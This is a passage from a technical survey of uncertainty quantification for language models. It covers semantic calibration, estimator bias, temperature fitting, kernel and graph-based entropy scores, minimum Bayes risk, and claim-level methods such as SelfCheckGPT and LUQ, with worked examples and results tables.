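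The underconfidence arises because the most common answer is nearly always right but often makes up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem, and its other attempts give many different wrong answers. The right answer will almost always be the most common one, so accuracy will be close to 100%, but confidence will be about 0.6, giving a calibration error of nearly 0.4. A majority vote also helps most in this situation, because it raises accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%.

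**Can the model predict its own answers?** The theory's main condition concerns the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so one can test it without any reference answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The procedure was:

1. Sample 50 answers to each GSM8K question from the original model and extract the final answers.
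2. Train the additional weights to produce those final answers immediately after the question, without any reasoning.
3. On 2,000 new questions, measure how far the resulting distribution is from that of the original model.

The measure in step 3 is the adapted model's average log loss on the original model's answers, minus the original model's semantic entropy. It would be 0 if the adapted model predicted the distribution perfectly. The loss can't fall below the semantic entropy, because even a perfect forecast of a random answer has some loss.

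The experiments covered five Qwen2.5 base models in all three answer styles, for a total of 15 combinations. Calibration was good when the answers were easy to predict and poor when they were hard to predict. The hard-to-predict group contained all the chain-of-thought combinations, along with the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

Much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and something else about reasoning could cause both problems. The small model is informative because it is a base model that answered without reasoning. A simple rule based on model type and answer style would predict good calibration, but the LoRA test correctly identified the model as an exception. This single case is encouraging but far from conclusive.

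### Bias from choosing and scoring with the same samples

The procedure above uses the same samples to choose the top answer and to measure its confidence. This makes the confidence too high on average, because the sampling noise that can help an answer rank first also raises its share of the samples.

Suppose that a model gives two answers with equal probability. The true semantic confidence is 0.5. Ten samples will split 5–5 in 25% of runs, 6–4 in 41%, 7–3 in 23%, and more unevenly in the remaining 11%. The larger share can't be below 0.5, and averages about 0.62. The bias shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows:

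| Number of samples | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the more common answer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues study this bias in a framework called Sem-ECE, for semantic-sampling expected calibration error. It has two ways of estimating confidence:

- The same-sample estimator chooses the most common answer and reports its share of the same samples.
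- The held-out estimator chooses the most common answer in one block of samples and reports that answer's share of a separate block.

With two equally likely answers, the held-out estimate averages 0.5, because the second block played no part in choosing the winner. When the probabilities differ, however, the first block may choose the less likely answer, which lowers the average. This table assumes that ten samples choose the answer, with ties broken at random, and that the held-out estimator then uses new samples:

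| True probabilities | True semantic confidence | Same-sample average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the less likely answer wins about 27% of the time. Its true probability is 0.4, so these cases make the held-out average 0.05 too low.

The held-out share is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the answer that the first block chose, which is the relevant probability if an operator returns that answer to a user. The estimate is too low only as a measure of how often the model gives its true modal answer, which the operator may have failed to identify.

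Wang and colleagues prove that both calibration errors approach the values one would calculate from the exact semantic probabilities as the number of samples grows. The biases shrink exponentially with the number of samples when one answer has a clear lead, but only in proportion to one over the square root of that number when the top two answers are close.

They also compare the estimators for overconfident models. With 50 samples, and assuming that the top two answers have nearly all the probability, the result depends on the gap between them:

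| Gap between the top two answers | Comparison of the estimators |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.09 | The held-out calibration error is lower and closer to the true value |
| About 0.09 to 0.20 | The held-out calibration error is lower but further from the true value |
| Above about 0.20 | The two are almost the same |

The upper boundary varies slightly with the number of different answers. The middle row shows why a lower calibration error doesn't by itself make an estimator better. If a model is overconfident, any method that reduces its confidence will lower the measured error, even one that underestimates how often the model gives its top answer.

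### Results on five commercial models

Wang and colleagues applied both estimators to the five commercial models whose stated percentages they had tested. They drew 50 answers per question and used all 50 for the same-sample estimator. For the held-out estimator, they split the answers into two blocks of 25 and averaged the results over ten random splits. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, grouped the answers by meaning.

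The table shows the calibration error of the agreement between samples on held-out data. The number in brackets is that error minus the error of the model's stated percentage, so a negative number means the agreement was better calibrated.

| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 (−0.34) | 0.45 (−0.23) | 0.26 (−0.11) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 (+0.14) | 0.44 (−0.02) | 0.39 (+0.11) |
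| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 (−0.20) | 0.52 (−0.27) | 0.31 (−0.15) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 (−0.26) | 0.58 (−0.15) | 0.30 (−0.13) |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 (−0.09) | 0.67 (−0.14) | 0.47 (0.00) |

Sampling gave a lower error than the stated percentage in 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral Large on PopQA, where the difference was 0.001. Even the lowest error in the table is 0.17, so none of these scores can be used as a probability of correctness without further adjustment.

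The choice of estimator made little difference overall. The held-out error was lower in every combination, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. On questions where the top two answers were close, the difference was typically about 0.05. Selection bias therefore explains only a small part of the error at this sample size.

Most of the calibration error comes from models repeating wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average same-sample confidence of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference, 0.353, equals its same-sample calibration error, so essentially all of it is overconfidence. More samples would give a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with itself, but wouldn't make that agreement a better indicator of whether its answers are correct.

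Question difficulty alone may not explain these results. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on it when answering directly. The high errors of the commercial models fit the theory's prediction that training after the base stage can break calibration. But they are weak evidence for it, because the two studies used different models, prompts and grouping methods, and nobody outside the companies can run the corresponding base models.

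### Fitting one temperature

If later training has made the output distribution too narrow or too wide, changing the sampling temperature may correct this. Researchers often choose a standard value, such as 0.5 or 1. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) instead fitted the temperature to questions with known answers.

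The method fits one temperature for each pair of model and question set by minimising a loss on the tokens of the reference answers. The loss is either the usual log loss or a variant that rewards spreading out the probabilities wherever the model's top token is wrong. The program then samples ten answers at the fitted temperature, groups them by entailment, and computes the confidence. The fitting never uses the meaning classes, so it is not guaranteed to improve semantic calibration.

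Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA and Natural Questions (questions from web searches) required the models to answer from memory, whereas SQuAD supplied a passage containing the answer. Their calibration measure resembles the ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of predictions. These are the errors when confidence is the top answer's share of the samples:

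| Model and question set | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
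| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 8B, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |

Fitting the temperature greatly reduced the calibration error on Natural Questions. It also helped two of the three models on TriviaQA, while for Ministral a temperature of 0.5 worked as well as the fitted one. On SQuAD, the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly and were well calibrated before fitting. Fitting slightly increased the error there for Llama and Qwen.

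The ranking of answers still improved on SQuAD. For Qwen, the AUROC rose from 0.62 at temperature 0.5 to 0.73 at the fitted temperature. The fitted temperature can change both the ranking and the accuracy because it changes which answers the model produces, whereas a temperature applied after sampling would only rescale the scores.

Calibration error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions fell sharply when the temperature dropped from 1.0 to 0.5. This is puzzling because Lamb and colleagues describe the standard approaches as often overconfident. Lowering the temperature normally increases the share of the most common answer, which should make overconfidence worse. Either confidence was too low at temperature 1.0, or the lower temperature improved the accuracy of the top answer enough to outweigh the rise in confidence. Calibration error has no sign, so these figures don't show which explanation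 is right.

The correctness label is also lenient. Lamb and colleagues took up to four answers from the largest class and counted the prediction as correct if any of them matched the reference. This protects against differences in wording, but if the grouping rule has wrongly merged two answers, the prediction gets more than one chance to be right. The resulting accuracy would be too high, which would hide some overconfidence.

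Lamb and colleagues compared the single temperature with two more flexible methods. One learns a different temperature for each position in the text, and the other learns a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama on Natural Questions, these had errors of 0.149 and 0.168 respectively, compared with 0.057 for the single temperature. Lamb and colleagues suggest that a flexible method can reduce its training loss by adjusting common filler words, which have little to do with the answer's meaning. A single temperature has to suit the whole sequence, so it is less able to do this.

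The fitted temperature also helped semantic entropy distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.77 at temperature 1.0, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.85 at the fitted temperature. Lamb and colleagues obtained these figures by grading the answer in the largest class. When they instead graded a separate greedy answer, as earlier studies had done, the AUROC at the fitted temperature was about the same on TriviaQA but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on SQuAD. The entropy is computed from the samples, so it is less informative about an answer produced differently.

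For Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 25, with smaller gains after about 10. The AUROC barely changed. Selection bias may explain part of this pattern, since it inflates the top share most when there are few samples.

Fitting a temperature takes little compute but needs graded examples. Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 training questions from each set, plus 2,000 for choosing settings, and refitted for every model and question set. Fitting a single number may need far fewer examples, but they did not test how few would be enough. The method also requires control over the temperature and access to the model's token scores during fitting, which rules out many commercial interfaces.

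## Graded similarity and the answer with the highest expected agreement

A grouping rule puts two answers either in the same class or in different classes, without recording how similar they are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being just as different as "apple" and "house".

Two questions put to Llama 3.1 8B show how this can mislead. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists ten sampled answers to each. The first question was which organs lupus mostly affects. All ten answers included the skin and the kidneys, but eight also included the joints, five the heart and three the brain. The second was which financial statement involves every part of the accounting equation. Five answers were the balance sheet, three the cash flow statement, one the income statement and one the statement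 of equity.

Suppose that a strict rule treats each different list of organs as a separate answer, and that the similarity of two lists is the number of organs they share divided by the number that appear in either list. Different financial statements have similarity 0.

| | Lupus | Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning classes | 7 | 4 |
| Share of the largest class | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.83 | 1.17 |
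| Average similarity between samples | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Model's greedy answer | Correct | Wrong |

Semantic entropy makes the accounting answer look safer, while average similarity favours the lupus answer, which was the correct one.

### Scores from a similarity matrix

Lin and colleagues replace the classes with an m × m matrix for m sampled answers, where the entry wᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j, from 0 to 1. They prefer to measure similarity by an NLI classifier's probability of entailment, averaged over the two directions.

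Similarity can also be measured by the words two answers share, or by the probability that they do not contradict each other. The second measure can fail badly on vague answers. Asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave ten answers, including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of them contradict each other, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low, while the entailment-based score was high.

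The simplest score is an answer's average similarity to all the samples, itself included:

C(x, sⱼ) = (1/m) Σ wᵢⱼ, over all samples i

The uncertainty score for the question is 1 minus the average of these values. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and follows the meaning classes, C is the share of samples in the answer's class, and the uncertainty score is 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of each class. Like semantic entropy, the score is 0 when all the answers agree, but the two are different quantities. For ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.54 and the entropy is 0.90.

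Another of their scores estimates the number of meanings without requiring a whole number. It divides each wᵢⱼ by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the sum of row i, and adds up the positive eigenvalues of the result. (Eigenvalues describe the strength of the independent patterns that make up a matrix.) When answers fall into clean classes, each class contributes exactly 1, so the score equals the number of classes. For just two answers with similarity w, it is 2/(1 + w):

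| Similarity of the two answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of meanings | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

This score generalises the class count, not semantic entropy. When the answers fall into cleanly separated classes, it equals 2 for both a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split. A third score, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to represent the answers as points and measures how far each is from their centre.

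Lin and colleagues compared these scores with semantic entropy on three question sets and three open models. The eigenvalue score had a higher AURAC than semantic entropy in seven of the nine combinations. The difference ranged from −0.9 to +5.9 percentage points and averaged +1.9. Their baseline was the 2023 form of semantic entropy, so some of the gain may come from the error in that form's formula. The three scores performed about equally well, and the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of score.

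### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin and colleagues keep the entropy but compute it from a similarity matrix. They use a kernel, here a symmetric matrix K whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. The eigenvalues can therefore take the place of class probabilities:

KLE(x) = −Σ λ ln λ

This quantity, called the von Neumann entropy in physics, equals semantic entropy for one particular kernel. The kernel's entry for two answers in the same class is the probability of the class divided by the number of answers in it, and its entry for answers in different classes is 0. Each class then produces one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its probability.

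Other kernels allow partial similarity. Suppose answers A, B and C have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and A has nothing in common with the other two. One possible kernel multiplies the similarity of each pair by the square root of the product of the two answers' shares.

| Similarity of B and C | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.54, 0.40, 0.06 | 0.86 |
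| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.67 |

The first row is the semantic entropy with three classes, and the last is the semantic entropy after merging B and C.

The version that Nikitin and colleagues recommend works on individual answers:

1. Run an NLI classifier on each pair in both directions. Count 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two results to get the weight of the link between the answers.
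2. Put the weights in a matrix W, put its row sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = D − W.
3. Compute the heat kernel, e^(−tL). It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t, so two answers can become similar through a third.
4. Rescale the kernel so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and compute the entropy.

The user has to choose t. If t is too large, heat spreads evenly through any connected set of answers and the entropy falls towards 0. Nikitin and colleagues choose t based on how fast the entropy falls as they add links to artificial graphs. This method needs no graded answers, and it worked about as well as tuning t on a validation set.

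They tested 12 models on five question sets. Averaged over the sets, their method raised the AUROC from semantic entropy's 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B Instruct. They attribute the gains to answers that are similar but not strictly equal. This explanation fits the lupus question well, but both models gained most on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where a number close to the right one is still wrong. Graded weights may also help by reducing the effect of the classifier's mistakes, which create extra classes under a hard grouping rule.

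Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups, so the result no longer depends on sample order. They also replace the von Neumann entropy with a family of entropies whose parameter controls how much rare meanings count. To measure similarity, they multiply embedding similarity by mutual entailment, because embeddings alone can give a high score to contradictory answers on the same subject.

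### SeSE and nested groups

Zhao and colleagues argue that answers often form groups within groups, which a single matrix score doesn't reveal. Several answers about planting trees and several about building parks might form two groups inside a larger one about greening a city. Their method, SeSE (semantic structural entropy), looks for this structure as follows:

1. Link each answer to every other, with a weight equal to the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutral. The weight from A to B can differ from the weight from B to A.
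2. Divide the weights leaving each answer by their total, so that they become the probabilities of a random walk from answer to answer.
3. Build a tree of nested groups, at each step making the change that most reduces the structural entropy. Stop when no change helps or the tree reaches a set height.
4. Report the entropy of the finished tree.

Structural entropy measures how many bits it takes to describe the walk. If the walk usually stays inside one group, the description can name the group once and then only the answers within it, much as directions within a city need not repeat the city's name. Up to a constant factor, the formula is

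SeSE = −Σ g(α) log₂[V(α) / V(parent of α)]

The sum covers every group α in the tree, including single answers. V(α) is the share of time the walk spends in the group, and g(α) is the share of steps that enter it from outside.

Zhao and colleagues prove that SeSE equals semantic entropy for a one-layer tree on a graph with one point per meaning class, where the walk moves to each class with that class's probability. In practice, they use one point per answer, and a one-layer tree on that graph doesn't give semantic entropy. If ten answers are identical, the walk visits each equally often and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Ten equally unrelated answers also give 3.32 bits, because step 2 removes the overall level of similarity. In their tests, the best trees had two or three layers.

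The experiments covered newer models than most work on semantic entropy. These are average AUROCs over five question sets:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

For all four models, Kernel Language Entropy provided more than half of the improvement over semantic entropy, so the nested groups seem to add less than graded similarity does.

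Graded scores do not always have an advantage. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 methods on four open models and GPT-4.1, though not Kernel Language Entropy or SeSE. They measured how much accuracy improves as an operator rejects the most uncertain answers, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. On 539 questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589, compared with 0.580 for Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score and 0.555 for average similarity.

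They then rewrote the questions so that any of several answers would be correct. The scores fell to 0.429, 0.420 and 0.394. Graded similarity can capture the overlap between two lists of organs, but a camel and a scorpion remain dissimilar even when the question asks for any desert animal.

### Choosing the answer with the highest expected agreement

The graph scores describe how much the samples agree, but most don't say which answer to return. A rule from decision theory gives both a prediction and a number to go with it. For each candidate y, it computes the expected similarity to an answer s drawn from the model:

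A(y) = Σ p(s | x) × S(y, s), over all answers s

The prediction is the candidate with the highest A(y), and that value is the confidence. This choice also minimises the expected risk when risk is defined as 1 − S, so the method is called minimum Bayes risk. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, interpret S(y, s) as how useful y would be to the user if s were the true answer. Because the true answer is unknown, the method uses the model's own distribution in its place.

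For the three answers A, B and C, with a similarity of 0.8 between B and C, the calculation is:

| Answer | Share | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.53 |

The rule returns B, although A is the most frequent answer. If S is 1 for answers in the same meaning class and 0 otherwise, the rule returns the most frequent answer, and its confidence is the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues test for calibration. Minimum Bayes risk therefore extends their definition to answers that overlap.

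In practice, a program estimates A(y) by averaging over samples. The candidates can be those samples or a separate set. An operator who returns one random sample without comparing candidates should instead report the expected agreement of a random answer, which is 0.485 in the example (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.53). Wang and Holmes show that this case corresponds to the average similarity of Lin and colleagues, and they stress that the measure of uncertainty has to match how the system picks its answer.

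The user's purpose determines S. Wang and Holmes imagine a model that is certain of an answer and can give many facts, each of which fully supports it. Each time the model responds, it adds a different selection of these facts to the answer. Few of the responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is high, as it could be if the model were uncertain of the answer. If S compares only the answers to the question, the expected agreement is close to 1.

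### What the number means

Two answers with the same expected agreement can carry different risks for someone who needs a fully correct answer. One answer may match 55% of the samples exactly and have nothing in common with the rest, while another has a similarity of 0.55 to every sample. Both have an expected agreement of 0.55, so this score is not the probability that an answer is right.

Expected similarity can still be checked for calibration. Wang and Holmes group questions by expected similarity and compare it with the average similarity between the returned answers and the reference answers in each group. With the same zero-or-one similarity, this becomes the ordinary calibration error. With other similarity measures, the check doesn't require judging answers right or wrong. For the lupus question, the list with the highest expected agreement is "skin, joints and kidneys", at 0.72.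 The reference answer lists the kidney, brain, heart and skin, so the actual similarity is only 0.40. A single question can't establish miscalibration, but a similar gap across many questions would.

Wang and Holmes tested the definition on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, using ten samples per question and GPT-4o mini to rate similarity. Expected similarity generally had a lower calibration error than P(True) or a stated percentage, except on TruthfulQA. It had an advantage in this comparison, because it was the only one of the three to use the similarity ratings that also graded the answers.

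Wang and Holmes also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. The calibration error rose only slightly, again except on TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger effects from instruction tuning, but they tested the share of the most common answer against a strict label, whereas Wang and Holmes tested random answers against a graded label.

Translation shows the advantage of a graded definition more clearly, because two good translations rarely match exactly. Wang and Holmes measured the similarity of translations from English into Tamil and Kurdish with chrF, a score based on shared runs of characters. The average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures concern resemblance to a reference translation, and a good translation in different words can have a low chrF score.

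The choice of similarity measure S can also change which answer the rule returns. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 40% of samples, Sydney in 35% and Melbourne in 25%, and S gives Canberra zero similarity to the other two. The rule then returns Sydney if the similarity between Sydney and Melbourne is above 0.2, and Canberra if it is below. A measure that sets this similarity at 0.8 because both are large coastal cities would therefore make the rule return Sydney, while a majority vote would correctly return Canberra. Partial credit makes sense for a list of organs, where a user benefits from a partly correct answer, but not for a question with one acceptable city.

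### Combining agreement with string probability

Expected agreement ignores the token probabilities of the answer that the system returns. Vashurin and colleagues proposed a method called CoCoA in 2025 that uses both. Starting from minimum Bayes risk, they multiply two measures of doubt about the returned answer y:

CoCoA(y) = u(y) × (average of 1 − S(y, s) over the samples)

The first factor, u(y), can be the negative logarithm of the string probability, a length-corrected version of it, or the average entropy of the next-token distributions. With the negative logarithm, if y has a string probability of 0.3 and an average similarity of 0.55 to the samples, the score is 1.20 × (1 − 0.55), or 0.54. If every sample agrees with y, the score is 0 however improbable the exact wording is, so the second factor removes uncertainty that comes only from wording. The score measures uncertainty but can't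 be interpreted as a probability.

In the comparison by Goloburda and colleagues, some of whom also developed CoCoA, multiplying by disagreement improved all three versions of u(y) on questions with one right answer:

| First factor | Alone | With CoCoA |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| String probability, adjusted for length | 0.556 | 0.580 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.605 |

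The best version was only 0.016 ahead of semantic entropy. When several answers were valid, all three versions scored slightly below it.

### Letting a model pick the most consistent answer

In universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program samples several answers, puts them all in one prompt, and asks the model to select the one most consistent with the rest. The method needs no explicit similarity measure, and it takes one extra call to the model instead of a comparison for every pair of answers. It extends majority voting to summaries and other free text from which a program can't extract a short final answer.

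The model's choice resembles the minimum Bayes risk answer, but nobody specifies what counts as similar, and the model may apply different standards to different questions. Prompt length limits how many answers the model can compare. The method also doesn't return a confidence score, so an operator who needs one has to compute it separately, for example as the average similarity of the selected answer to the other samples.

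## Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer can be partly right, and two versions of it can differ without contradicting each other. Claim-level methods therefore divide a text into claims, short statements that can be true or false on their own, and score each one.

### Why comparing whole texts fails

Suppose a model writes ten short biographies of the same chemist. One gives her birthplace, her doctorate and a prize. Another gives the doctorate, a teaching post in Geneva and her two children. Neither entails the other, so bidirectional entailment puts them in separate classes. If each of the ten biographies contains a different selection of facts, the largest class has a share of 0.1 and the semantic entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. This can happen even when every fact is true. Farquhar and colleagues describe the model in this case as uncertain about the order of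 the facts rather than the facts themselves.

Graded similarity can fail in the opposite way. Two 200-word biographies that differ only in the year of birth contradict each other, but almost all of their content matches. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that similarity scores designed for short answers are unexpectedly high for every pair of long ones.

They tested this on biographies by six models, averaging more than 200 words each. They compared each uncertainty score with the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, as measured by *FActScore*. On 50 texts, this share had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. A good uncertainty score should have a correlation close to −1 with this share. The number of meaning classes had an average correlation of only −0.23 over the six models, and −0.08 for GPT-4.

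### Writing questions that a claim would answer

Farquhar and colleagues make the samples comparable by turning each claim back into a question:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without revealing the claim's specific facts.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The prompt includes the text written so far.
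4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, then computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Because the question fixes the topic, different answers are now more likely to be real disagreements. Take the claim "She was born in Lyon in 1921". If all three answers to "In which city was she born?" are Lyon, the entropy is 0. If the answers to "In what year was she born?" are 1921, 1919 and 1923, the original claim and the three answers split 2–1–1, and the entropy is 1.04. The average over the two questions, 0.52, correctly marks the claim as doubtful but doesn't show that only the year is in doubt.

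Refusals need separate treatment because they agree with one another, which lowers the entropy. Three replies of "unknown" together with the original claim would give an entropy of only 0.56. Farquhar and colleagues instead set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

They tested the procedure on biographies of 21 people, written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. These people had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 extracted 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with its division of the text in every case. They labelled each claim by hand and found 45 false.

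Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true and using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. It also gave the highest accuracy until the most doubtful 20% of claims were rejected, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. The sample had only 45 false claims, so an AUROC of around 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04, or more if errors cluster within biographies.

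Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of error, because some questions miss the point of the claim. For "She won the prize in 1961", a question like "What happened in 1961?" would produce varied answers even from a model that answers direct questions about the prize correctly. The procedure also takes 20 calls per claim, two to write questions and 18 to answer them, before any comparison of meanings.

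*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a family of methods that includes this procedure. Other methods can use sentences instead of claims as the unit, or replace the entropy with another measure of agreement, such as embedding similarity or the share of answers that match exactly.

### Counting support in other samples

An approach that takes less compute skips the questions and checks each statement against other complete texts from the same model. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) did this sentence by sentence, generating one main passage and 20 further passages at temperature 1, then measuring how much the 20 agreed with each sentence of the main one. The method needs only text, so it works even when token probabilities are unavailable.

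The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly inaccurate and 40% entirely inaccurate. The first column of results shows the area under the precision–recall curve for finding sentences with any error. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, and recall is the share of sentences with errors that the method flags. The second column shows the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

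| How the method scores a sentence | Finding inaccurate sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | – |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely token | 0.875 | 0.578 |
| Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 0.820 | 0.582 |
| Multiple-choice questions, answered from each sample | 0.843 | 0.611 |
| How rare its rarest word is in the samples | 0.856 | 0.647 |
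| NLI classifier checks for contradiction | 0.925 | 0.741 |
| Language model judges whether each sample supports it | 0.934 | 0.783 |

The best method's correlation fell only from 0.783 to 0.765 when it used four samples instead of 20. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.859. Checking the answer against an outside source therefore caught errors that checking it against the model's own samples missed.

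Zhang and colleagues' method, LUQ, applies the NLI check to every sampled text instead of only the main one. It splits each text into sentences, estimates how strongly each of the other texts supports each sentence, and averages the results. The output is one uncertainty score for the question. These are the average correlations with the share of supported facts in the biographies:

| Score | Average correlation over six models |
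|---|---|
| Number of meaning classes | −0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues | −0.50 |
| Embedding-based similarity of whole texts | −0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI classifier | −0.69 |
| LUQ | −0.73 |

Like Lin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure entailment instead of the absence of contradiction. This choice makes no difference in LUQ or SelfCheckGPT, because both drop the classifier's "neutral" result and rescale the other two to add up to 1, so the entailment score is 1 minus the contradiction score. LUQ's advantage over SelfCheckGPT more likely comes from averaging over all the texts, which reduces noise.

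Ignoring the neutral result also creates a problem when a sample doesn't mention a fact. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, the rescaled support is 0.67. Swapping the last two probabilities changes it to 0.33. The score then depends on a tiny difference between two small probabilities, which has little to do with whether the fact is true.

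Counting the samples that entail a claim avoids this problem, but samples that omit the fact then count as not supporting the claim. A true fact that appears in only one of five sampled biographies gets 0.2, even if the model would output it every time when asked directly. The support score estimates how often a sample both mentions a fact and is consistent with the claim about it. Asking a direct question removes the dependence on whether a sample happens to mention the fact.

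LUQ can still help an operator decide which questions to leave unanswered. When GPT-3.5 declined the 15% of biographies with the highest LUQ uncertainty, the average share of supported facts rose from 68% to 75%. Part of this gain may come from declining biographies of obscure people, for whom the models generally made more errors and had higher uncertainty.

### Linking claims and samples in a graph

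Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also use information about which samples support each claim. They extract the claims from all the sampled texts, merge duplicates, and draw a graph with one point for each claim and one for each text. A line connects a claim to every text that entails it. The number of lines at a claim is its support count, and other measures of its position in the graph can serve as confidence scores.

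One such measure is closeness centrality. In its standard form, it divides the number of other points by the sum of their distances from the claim, where distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. Here is an invented graph with five texts and four claims:

| Claim | Texts that support it | Support | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| B | 2, 3 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| C | 3, 4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
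| D | 4, 5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Claims B and D have equal support, but B gets a higher score because its texts share more content with the others. This makes sense if D comes from two unusual texts that describe the wrong person. But C has the highest closeness, despite having less support than A, because it connects two parts of the graph, and that is not obviously evidence that a claim is true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance which centrality measures will work, and they choose among them by testing each against the factual accuracy of the claims.

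A later comparison on six models suggests that the graph adds little to the count. On biographies, closeness had an average AUROC of 0.841 and simple support had 0.833. On a broader set of topics, simple support was slightly higher, at 0.723 compared with 0.714 for closeness.

### Token probabilities for each claim

The methods above all need extra samples. Liu and colleagues, whose LitCab method adjusts a model's token probabilities, instead take each claim's confidence from the original text:

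1. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from the paragraph.
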